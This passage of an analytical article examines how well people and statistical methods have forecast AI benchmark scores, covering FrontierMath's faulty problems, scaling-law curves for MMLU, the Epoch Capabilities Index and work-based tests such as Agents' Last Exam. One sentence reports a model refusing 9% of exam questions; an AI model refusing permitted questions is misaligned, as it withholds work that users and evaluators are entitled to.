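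The apparent five-year error is based on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the earlier leaders one each. Using the earlier formula for sampling error, the 95% margin on five out of 15 is about 24 points. The test's operators also release new sets regularly, and the question counts the highest score on any of them, so a model that happens to do well on one easy set can decide the result. The experts were probably too cautious, but one small set is not enough to estimate by how much.

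### The corrected version of FrontierMath

The forecasts of FrontierMath have a larger weakness, because many of the benchmark's problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. In the main set, which the forecasts concern, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Thus 128 of the original 300 problems, or 43%, had been faulty.

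If a model could not earn the mark on any of the 128 flawed problems, a perfect model would have scored only 172/300, or 57%, on the original test. If errors prevented a model from earning the mark on only a third of the 300 problems, the noise ceiling was about 67%. The higher figure is more likely. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that various models had already solved 57% of the uncorrected problems at least once, when no model had scored above 29% in a single run. If the ceiling were 57%, those models would together have solved every sound problem.

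The 2025 score of 40.7% on the original test therefore corresponds to between 61% (0.407/0.67) and 71% (0.407/0.57) of the sound problems. In Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey, written before the errors were discovered, its author wrote that 75% had seemed a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, since about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The author attributed the miss to misjudging which problems are hard for models and to reading too much into o3's results, but faulty problems probably explain a good part of it. The survey's respondents forecast the published score almost exactly, but they could not have known that the test understated what the models could do.

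The correction also matters for LEAP's later dates. If the problems change, the panel's rules call for the Forecasting Research Institute to have the leading models tested on the original April 2025 version, or to consult independent experts if that proves impossible. Under a strict reading, the experts' median forecast of 75% for 2030 must turn out too high, because even a perfect model could not score that much on the original version. On the corrected version, a model had already passed 75% by September 2026, more than four years early.

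### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most and AI experts by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The comparison included Todd's own forecasts. One was a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but models had already reached 94% by September.

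The 62-point gap mixes two versions of the test. A score of 94% was out of reach on the original, so it must come from the corrected one. On the original, the same model would have scored roughly

- 0.94 × 57% = 54%, if no faulty problem earned the mark
- 0.94 × 67% = 63%, if a third of the problems were out of reach

Todd's forecast would then have been 22 to 31 points too low. On these assumptions, the correction accounts for half to two thirds of the gap, and the rest comes from faster progress than Todd expected.

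There is also some doubt about the date of Todd's 32% forecast. Todd made it as a member of LEAP, whose first survey asked about January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031, not the end of 2026. Todd also describes it as more bullish than most. That fits January 1, 2026, for which the experts' median was 31%, but not the end of 2026, which is roughly halfway to the 2028 date, for which the median was 55%. If the forecast was for January 1, 2026, it was about 9 points too low, as the result on the original test was 40.7%.

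Todd's other examples do not depend on the correction. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. LEAP also asked about the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026: 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Todd, who had predicted six hours, reports that models passed three hours in April.

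These cases support the claim that most people expected too little progress, but not that superforecasters did worse than experts. The two groups made similar forecasts for FrontierMath, and the superforecasters' forecast for task length was slightly higher.

Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The two rises are close in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81. The rule of thumb that scores double works only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double.

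### How the misses compare

The table lists the forecasts above that can be compared with a result, except those on task length and the Millennium Prize Problems. For HLE, it uses the forecast from the larger Metaculus crowd.

| Test | Forecasters | Time ahead | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Metaculus, 60 people | Under 10 months | 50.1% | 38.3%, or 45.8% with tools |
| QuALITY, hard part | Metaculus | Up to 3 years | 80.6 | 69.7 |
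| SWE-bench Verified | AI Digest survey | About a year | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, original | AI Digest survey | About a year | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, original | LEAP experts | About half a year | 31% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | AI Digest survey | About a year | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | AI Digest survey | About a year | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | AI Digest survey | About a year | 62% | 82% |
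| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | LEAP experts | About a year | 14% | At least 33% |

Forecasts were too high on both exams that test knowledge or reading. The largest underestimates were on tests of programming, security and computer use, where a model has to carry out a task. Developers were putting much of their effort into such tasks, which might explain the difference, although the forecast was also too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that developers favor.

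FrontierMath is the only test for which two groups forecast the same result, and the group that forecast earlier was more accurate. Readers of the AI Digest were more inclined to expect fast progress, but they had also seen a higher starting score. They expected a rise of 16 points from the 24% that OpenAI had reported, while LEAP's experts expected a rise of 12 points from the 19% that Epoch AI had measured. The starting scores differed by 5 points, which is more than half of the 9-point difference between the groups' median forecasts.

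Nobody can yet say how well these groups forecast over longer periods, because every forecast in the table, apart from those on the QuALITY question, was for a date at most about a year away.

Counting each test once, five of the eight results were above the median forecast and three were below. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of eight results would be above the median about 36% of the time. If forecasts were too low two times out of three, five or fewer would be above it about 53% of the time. The results are consistent with both assumptions, and they are not fully independent of each other.

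## Statistical extrapolation from compute, time and other benchmarks

Researchers can forecast a benchmark's best score by fitting a curve to past scores and extending it, rather than by asking people. The curve may relate a model's score to the compute used to train it, its release date, or its scores on other tests. A simple curve drawn in the spring of 2022, with a sensible ceiling, would have come within about five points of MMLU's best score in each of the next three years. But the forecast depends on assumptions that researchers cannot check against early scores, and the curves predict poorly when developers find a new way to improve models.

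### From computing to accuracy

The most regular relationship is between a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its training, and its loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. The loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and researchers call the formula for this a scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

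*L* = *c* / *C*^γ + *h*

Here *C* is the compute, and *h* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Researchers estimate *c*, γ and *h* by training models of several sizes. If γ were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the loss above *h*.

Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The balance between parameters and tokens also matters, as Chinchilla's lead over Gopher showed, so more detailed scaling laws have a separate term for each.

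Accuracy cannot follow the same formula, because it starts at the chance level and stops at a ceiling. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve instead:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(*a* + *b* ln *C*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*Universal scaling law* (2026) fits this curve to HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, with a floor of 25%. The curve becomes a straight line if one plots

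ln((accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − accuracy))

against the logarithm of compute. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, this expression is the ordinary log-odds.

Small models all score near the floor, so their scores contain almost no information about where accuracy will start to rise as compute increases. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore gives models hints of varying strength, fits one curve for accuracy as a function of both compute and hint strength, and uses that curve to estimate the accuracy of the largest models without hints.

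Researchers disagree about whether to predict accuracy directly from compute or in two stages, with loss predicted first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) counted an extrapolation as a success if its average relative error was below 10%, or 7 percentage points at an accuracy of 70%. Direct fits succeeded over a wide range of cutoffs between small and large models, while two-stage fits had larger errors and depended more on the cutoff. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) casts doubt on both methods. In the best case, accuracy is a linear function of some transformation of the loss, but this relationship does not hold for some tasks.

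In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted curves to the scores of models from several developers. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict the average score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, but not the scores on single tasks. Averaging helps because separate errors partly cancel. If a curve typically missed the score on each of 25 tasks by 15 points, and the errors were independent, it would typically miss the average by only 3. Averaging also helps with MMLU, whose score combines 57 subjects. But if an advance raises scores in every subject at once, the resulting errors don't cancel.

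### Fitting a curve to early MMLU scores

Developers often keep a model's training compute secret, so outsiders commonly use the date instead. The leaderboard kept by Hendrycks and colleagues has three scores by large models that saw only a few solved examples: 43.9% for GPT-3 (September 2020), 60.0% for Gopher (December 2021) and 67.5% for Chinchilla (March 2022). With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the transformed scores are −1.09, −0.13 and 0.27. The best straight line through them is

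−1.105 + 0.859*t*

where *t* is the number of years since September 2020. For June 2023, *t* is 2.75 and the line gives 1.257. Since σ(1.257) is 0.778, the forecast is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.778, or 83.4%.

Repeating the calculation with other ceilings gives:

| Assumed ceiling | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| 93.5% | 81.4% | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 83.4% | 91.9% | 96.4% |
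| Actual best score | 86.4% | 90.0% | 92.3% |

All three curves pass within about 2.5 points of each of the three early scores, so nobody could have chosen between them by fit in 2022. Their forecasts for June 2025 span almost 17 points. The curve with a ceiling of 93.5%, MMLU's estimated noise ceiling, gives the best forecast for that date, but the audit behind that estimate came out only in 2024.

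For June 2023, the curve with a 100% ceiling is about as accurate as Steinhardt's forecast of 82% and the Metaculus crowd's 83%, and far more accurate than Hypermind's 72.5%. This fits the XPT's finding that simple rules did as well as individual forecasters. The curve depends on the choice of points, though. Starting from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, the actual record in September 2020, lowers its June 2023 forecast from 83.4% to 78.9%. Fitting a straight line to only three dates also leaves just one degree of freedom for estimating the uncertainty.

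The best HLE score without tools recently rose by about 2.0 log-odds a year. Continuing at that speed from 56.8% in April 2026 would give 96% by October 2027, which is above every estimate of the exam's noise ceiling. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), language models did the extrapolation. GPT-5.4 gave the highest forecasts for October 2027, at 74% without tools and 82% with them.

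### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

A model's loss is much easier to predict than its accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difference to the way testers turn probabilities into marks:

1. The model gives the right option some probability, out of everything it might write next.
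2. The tester divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
3. The model earns the mark if the right option has the largest share.

The last two steps also depend on the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a 40% share on a four-option question earns the mark if the other 60% is spread evenly, since each wrong option then has 20%, but loses it if a single wrong option has more than 40%.

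A larger model can therefore be better at predicting the right answer and still do worse on the question, as in this invented case:

| Model | Probability of right option | Probabilities of wrong options | Right option's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 50% | 1 |
| Larger | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.02 | 40% | 0 |

With the larger model, the loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, as expected from a scaling law, but the mark falls from 1 to 0 because the model also assigns more probability to one wrong option.

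Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a family's results correlated with its compute. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used the probability of the right answer, but for only about 40% when they used that answer's share of the total probability of the listed options. Accuracy correlated with compute even less. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the relationship.

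These fluctuations don't entirely average out over a long exam, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them is close in probability to the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but their results show that this would be hard. Among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

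Their explanation applies to exams in which testers directly compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options, as in the original MMLU test. It applies less clearly to models that reason in writing before they choose, and it doesn't apply to HLE's short-answer questions, which list no wrong options.

### Predicting one test from others

Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so forecasters can use scores on other tests in place of compute. Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 open models from 21 families on common benchmarks, including MMLU. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, one weighted towards reasoning and the other towards programming, raised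 this to about 97%.

To predict another test, they fitted the log-odds of a model's accuracy as a weighted sum of these three components:

log-odds = α + β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃

Within a family of models trained the same way, each component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Different families gained different amounts of ability from the same compute, so a single compute curve fits a mixed group of models poorly.

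In their main test, they predicted the performance of strong models from weak ones, typically fitting the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicting the other 30. On four tasks where earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, the components predicted the rise much better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up. This is stronger evidence than the first test, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that did not yet exist. Their prediction of GPT-4's performance as an agent is weaker evidence, since they held out only one or two models on each agent benchmark.

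Two studies from 2026 confirm that scores have a simple structure, and also show its limits. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) started from a table of public scores for 84 models on 133 tests and found that two underlying dimensions captured most of the variation. Its program fills in missing scores from the known ones, but is unreliable for a model whose strengths resemble no other model's. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts GPQA Diamond from SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, with a line fitted to 34 models:

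GPQA Diamond = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified + 46.4

The line predicts a score of 87.9% for a model that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the best score at the end of 2025. The typical error is 8.2 points and the 95% margin is 16.2, so the range runs from about 72% to 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. That range is too wide to rank leading models, most of which now score above 90%. The errors also differ by company. Google's models score 5.5 points above the line on average, and Anthropic's score 6.9 points below it because they are relatively better at programming.

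### Back-tests of six methods

A back-test applies a forecasting method to old data and checks its predictions against what came next. Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They scored only the predictions for the best models available at each time.

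Each method started from either the training compute or the release date. Two went straight to the benchmark score. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then used an S-shaped curve to turn it into a score. One such measure was Ruan and colleagues' first component. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

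| Step in between | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component of test scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicted the component, a general measure, from the date, then predicted the score from the component. The date is a proxy for both growing compute and better training methods. Predicting the component first probably helped because its growth is close to linear and it combines many tests. The ranking of methods is uncertain because each group contained few record-setting models. Some test periods were also as short as two months, so an error of 8.2 points is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

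Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three harder tests for January 2026, going from the date to the Arena rating to the score. The low forecast assumed their own simple set-up for running the models, and the high one assumed the best set-ups that anyone had published. The AI Digest survey asked people about the same tests for almost the same date:

| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Result |
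|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | — | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the high forecasts were slightly more accurate than the survey, and both erred in the same directions. On RE-Bench, the survey was much more accurate than the formula. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside that range, but the range was almost eight years wide. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering.

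### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single exams saturate within a few years, which makes long trends hard to see. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

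Each model has a single ability value, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes with ability around that point. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model's ability must rise by about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

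A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from known scores. No model has to take every test, as long as the tests have enough models in common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, less than a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. The index now covers 264 models and 59 tests, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and HLE, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before the estimation, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and, where it knows a test's error rate, the highest score those errors allow counts as 1.

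The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a drawback of combining so many tests, since an index value has no direct meaning, unlike the length of a task. The S-shape is also partly a convention. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the predictions were about as good.

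### An exam score worked out from other tests

Predicting an HLE score takes two steps. The first is to estimate the model's ability from other tests by turning the formula around:

ability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

A hypothetical model scores 65% on WeirdML and 85% on ARC-AGI. Its WeirdML score implies an ability of 145.4 + 0.619/0.08, or 153.1, and its ARC-AGI score implies 145.4 + 1.735/0.21, or 153.7. A reasonable combined estimate is 153.5.

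The second step needs a difficulty and a slope for HLE, which can be estimated from three older models. OpenAI's o1 has an index of 142.7 and scored 8.0%, GPT-5 has 150.0 and scored 25.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 and scored 38.3% on the organizers' leaderboard. In log-odds, the scores are −2.44, −1.08 and −0.48. The best-fitting straight line of log-odds against index gives HLE a slope of 0.188 and a difficulty of 155.7. The invented model should therefore score σ(0.188 × (153.5 − 155.7)), or about 40%.

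The same curve can be tried on real models that played no part in fitting it:

| Model | Index | Predicted HLE score | Measured without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 39% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 45% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 47% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 60% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 78% | 53% |

The index values come from Epoch AI, and GPT-5.2's HLE score comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The prediction is close for the first two models and much too high for the last two.

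Wrong answer keys explain only a little of the gap between predicted and actual scores. If the highest achievable score is 84.6%, as the organizers estimate, the prediction for Opus 4.8 falls from 60% to 57%, and the one for Fable 5 from 78% to 71%. Fable 5 also refused 9% of the questions, but it would have scored only 62% even if it had answered all of those correctly. Uncertainty in the index doesn't explain the miss on Opus 4.8 either, since the 90% range for that model's index value, 155.6 to 159.8, corresponds to HLE scores between 50% and 68%.

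A more likely cause is that one number cannot describe every model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognizing places in images. Another analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, which its author called "Claudiness", that combines strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics. HLE has many mathematics questions and some with images. Differences in who ran the tests and which settings they used may also have contributed. The index also includes HLE, so a prediction from the other tests alone would probably have been slightly further off for the Claude models.

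Forecasting a date also requires extending the index through time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale, or about 13 points a year on the current one. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that rate gives 161 for June 2026, and their 95% range for the trend gives 159 to 163. The record that month was Claude Fable 5's 162.5. The index was therefore easy to forecast over these ten months, but Claude Fable 5's HLE score was about 25 points below the prediction.

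### New methods, extra computing and release dates

The index was much harder to forecast before reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, compared with 130 for the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That lead was more than a year of progress for the best models without training in long reasoning, which gained about 6 points a year. After o1-mini, the record rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

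If the older rate had continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June 2024, the best model in November 2025 would have had an index of about 138.5, which corresponds to a score of 4% on the HLE curve. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%. Ho and colleagues ran a similar back-test, extending the trend from the start of September 2024, and found that it underestimated progress only slightly over the next year. Their trend was steeper because they based it on a different set of older models.

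A new method may not raise scores on every test equally. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures, but not on WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML's older data covers less than two years, which may have been too little to detect a change. If the difference is real, a formula that assumes all scores rise together with one ability would be wrong for some tests.

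Forecasters have to judge whether to allow for further advances of this kind, because fitting a curve to past data cannot settle the question. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) modelled basic language ability and reasoning with separate S-shaped curves, and concluded that the length of task models can complete would soon level off. The evaluation group METR had fitted an exponential curve, which rises ever faster, to the same kind of data. The results differ because, as the paper acknowledges, its curves assume that progress levels off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Epoch AI's index, a different measure, rose from 156.2 to 162.5 in the four months after the paper.

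Another extrapolation failed within months. Researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that models could do without written reasoning. Their median prediction was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes in September 2026, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks, but even its lower limit is 8 minutes.

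Tools and spending at answer time also change scores without changing the model's training. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set-up, while the best public set-up for the same model reached 62.2%. A curve based on training compute would predict the same score for both. Epoch AI takes a model's best result across settings, which suits forecasts of record scores but mixes gains from better models with gains from more spending. For an exam like HLE, a forecaster needs separate curves for scores with and without tools, and neither curve has many data points yet.

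A formula based on compute predicts the score of a model of a given size, but not when a company will release it. A formula based on dates produces a smooth line, but records rise in steps. GPT-4 had an index of 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the next record-setter in Epoch AI's data, had 126.5 almost a year later. A trend of 6 points a year would have predicted a rise of nearly 6 points. Forecasters can correct any of these curves as Steinhardt did, by separately estimating the probability that a year passes without a major new model.

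## What exam scores and their forecasts show about the pace of progress

Forecasts of the best scores on MMLU and MATH were far too low, but public forecasts for HLE in 2025 were too high. When scores beat forecasts, people often conclude that AI as a whole is advancing faster than generally thought, and that machines that can do most human work are closer too. That conclusion follows only if exam scores reflect a general ability, if that ability carries over to work, and if people who misjudged an exam have probably misjudged AI's overall progress as well.

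### Whether different tests measure one ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In Ruan and colleagues' data, a single combination of scores accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between 77 models. Lewis (2026) compares this in *General capability* to human intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of problem also tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI sees the same pattern among the tests in the AI Digest survey. Scores on FrontierMath and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, correlate closely with scores on the survey's programming and security tests.

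But psychologists usually compare people of about the same age, while the AI data combine models released over several years. Any two quantities that rise over time will correlate, as shoe size and vocabulary do among children. Suppose scores on two tests both rise by 20 points a year, and models come out evenly over three years. Each model also does better or worse than the trend on each test, by a typical 5 points, and its luck on one test has nothing to do with its luck on the other. The trend then has a variance of 60²/12 = 300, and the correlation between the tests is

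300 / (300 + 5²) = 0.92

The correlation would be 0.25 among models released within the same six months and zero among those released on the same day. A high correlation across several years is therefore weak evidence of a shared ability.

Comparing models of about the same age removes most of the trend. Artificial Analysis published these results together in October 2026:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
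|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks on a computer) | 59% | 63% | 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 61% | 72% | 45% |

Kimi trails the other two by 16 to 31 points on every row, and its age can't explain the gap. So models differ broadly, even at one date. But which of the two leaders scores higher depends on the test. Kimi also had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models work at a computer's command line. Six different models held first place on at least one of the index's nine tests.

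A developer with more computing power and better data can raise many scores at once, so the broad differences in scores need not come from anything like human general intelligence. This tendency of scores to rise together is good enough for forecasting as long as developers spread their effort in the same way. They don't always do so, as the slow progress on the two vision benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest showed.

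Pace is even harder to measure, because exam scores are better for ranking models than for measuring the distance between them. Lewis points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test is not 50% better at math than someone who gets 4. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, has risen in a nearly straight line, while charts of the length of task that models can complete curve steeply upwards. Lewis thinks these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures ability itself.

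Lewis replaced each model's index value with its rank to show how little the index's exact intervals matter. The ranks and index values correlate at about 0.97, so the chart would look much the same with either. But ranks are clearly useless for measuring speed, because a company that split one large improvement into a hundred small releases would climb a hundred ranks instead of one.

Lewis also warns against treating agreement between measures as independent confirmation. Designers write tests that can distinguish between current models, so the tests change as the models do. Both the index and the task-length measure showed progress speeding up in 2024, which may partly reflect the tests people were building at the time, though this has not been demonstrated.

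### Exams and professional work

Phan and colleagues note that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest research ability or artificial general intelligence.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tried to test AI on actual work, using projects that took professionals hours to weeks rather than exam questions that take seconds or minutes. They also divided computer-based work into 55 fields, using the US government's classification of occupations, and checked which fields the older exams cover. MMLU covers 26, HLE 20 and GPQA 8.

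More than 250 professionals helped build the benchmark by contributing projects they had already completed. A model receives the instructions, the files and a computer with the relevant software, and works for up to five hours. Programs then compare its output with the expert's. On many tasks, the output scores zero unless it meets a basic condition. For example, a planned path for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would hit something it shouldn't, however smooth the finished surface.

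In the June 2026 results, the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, fully completed 24.0% of the tasks. It completed 38.1% of the easiest tier, 22.7% of the middle tier and none of the hardest. No system completed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier (2.6%). GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, an earlier command-line test.

These figures don't measure how much professional work AI can do. The designers filled the hardest tier with tasks chosen because current systems fail them, so its scores had to start near zero, much as HLE's did. Counting only complete successes also lowers the totals. On the easiest tier, the leading system earned 64.7% of the available partial credit.

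A comparison between models is more informative. Four of them also have HLE scores, mentioned earlier:

| Model | HLE without tools | Agents' Last Exam | Software used for Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 22.0% | Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 15.8% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 15.8% | Gemini CLI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 14.1% | OpenClaw |

The exam ranks the four models correctly, apart from a tie, so its scores give some information about how well they do work tasks. However, the surrounding software, which HLE doesn't test, can matter more than the differences in the table. GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw. Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of software, but only among well-built systems.

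Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, by cause. In about three quarters of them, the model had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. They blame a lack of specialized knowledge, since models often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the software that people in the field use. Evidently, a model can have extensive academic knowledge without knowing much about how a profession does its work.

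Newer models do much better on some professional tests. *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced 480 tasks, split equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, that professionals expected to take one to two hours. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6%. These scores have margins of error of nearly 5 points, so the order of the first two is uncertain. Sonnet 5.5 also leads Artificial Analysis's main test of office work, but its HLE score of 46.1% is almost 9 points below the top of the HLE leaderboard, so the model with the best exam score is not always the best at office work.

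Agents' Last Exam has longer and more varied tasks, and the two tests have different rules for success, so the difference between 24.0% and 75.5% does not measure progress since June.

GDPval measures work differently, using about 200 projects from the occupations that contribute most to GDP, graded by experts in each industry. Experts can judge reports and presentations that a program could not, but their time is expensive, and GDPval covers only 16 of the 55 fields by Sun and colleagues' count. Artificial Analysis removed its own version of GDPval from its main index in October 2026. It added FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model succeeds only if the maintainer of an open-source project would accept its change. Opus 5.5 has the best score, 46%.

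### Reliability on easy questions

Exam scores may not carry over to work partly because exams usually give credit for each answer separately. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure consistency instead. It has 544 prompts in families of four. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. When one success in several tries was enough, the top five models scored 100%. When they had to succeed every time across a family, their average fell to 85.8%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%.

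The designers kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. The exam therefore has more questions that models get wrong than an ordinary set of easy questions would, and its failure rates probably exaggerate how often people meet such errors. Visual perception played a part in 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text can expect fewer failures. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

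Small error rates still matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a project has 50 steps, a model gets each one right with the same probability, and one mistake ruins the result:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

In this calculation, a rise from 97% to 99% nearly triples the number of finished projects, although it would look like a small gain on a nearly saturated exam. Exam scores can therefore understate progress in work as well as overstate it. Real agents do better than the calculation suggests when they notice and correct their own mistakes, and worse when one error leads to others.

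### Time horizons and work inside AI companies

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. It works as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
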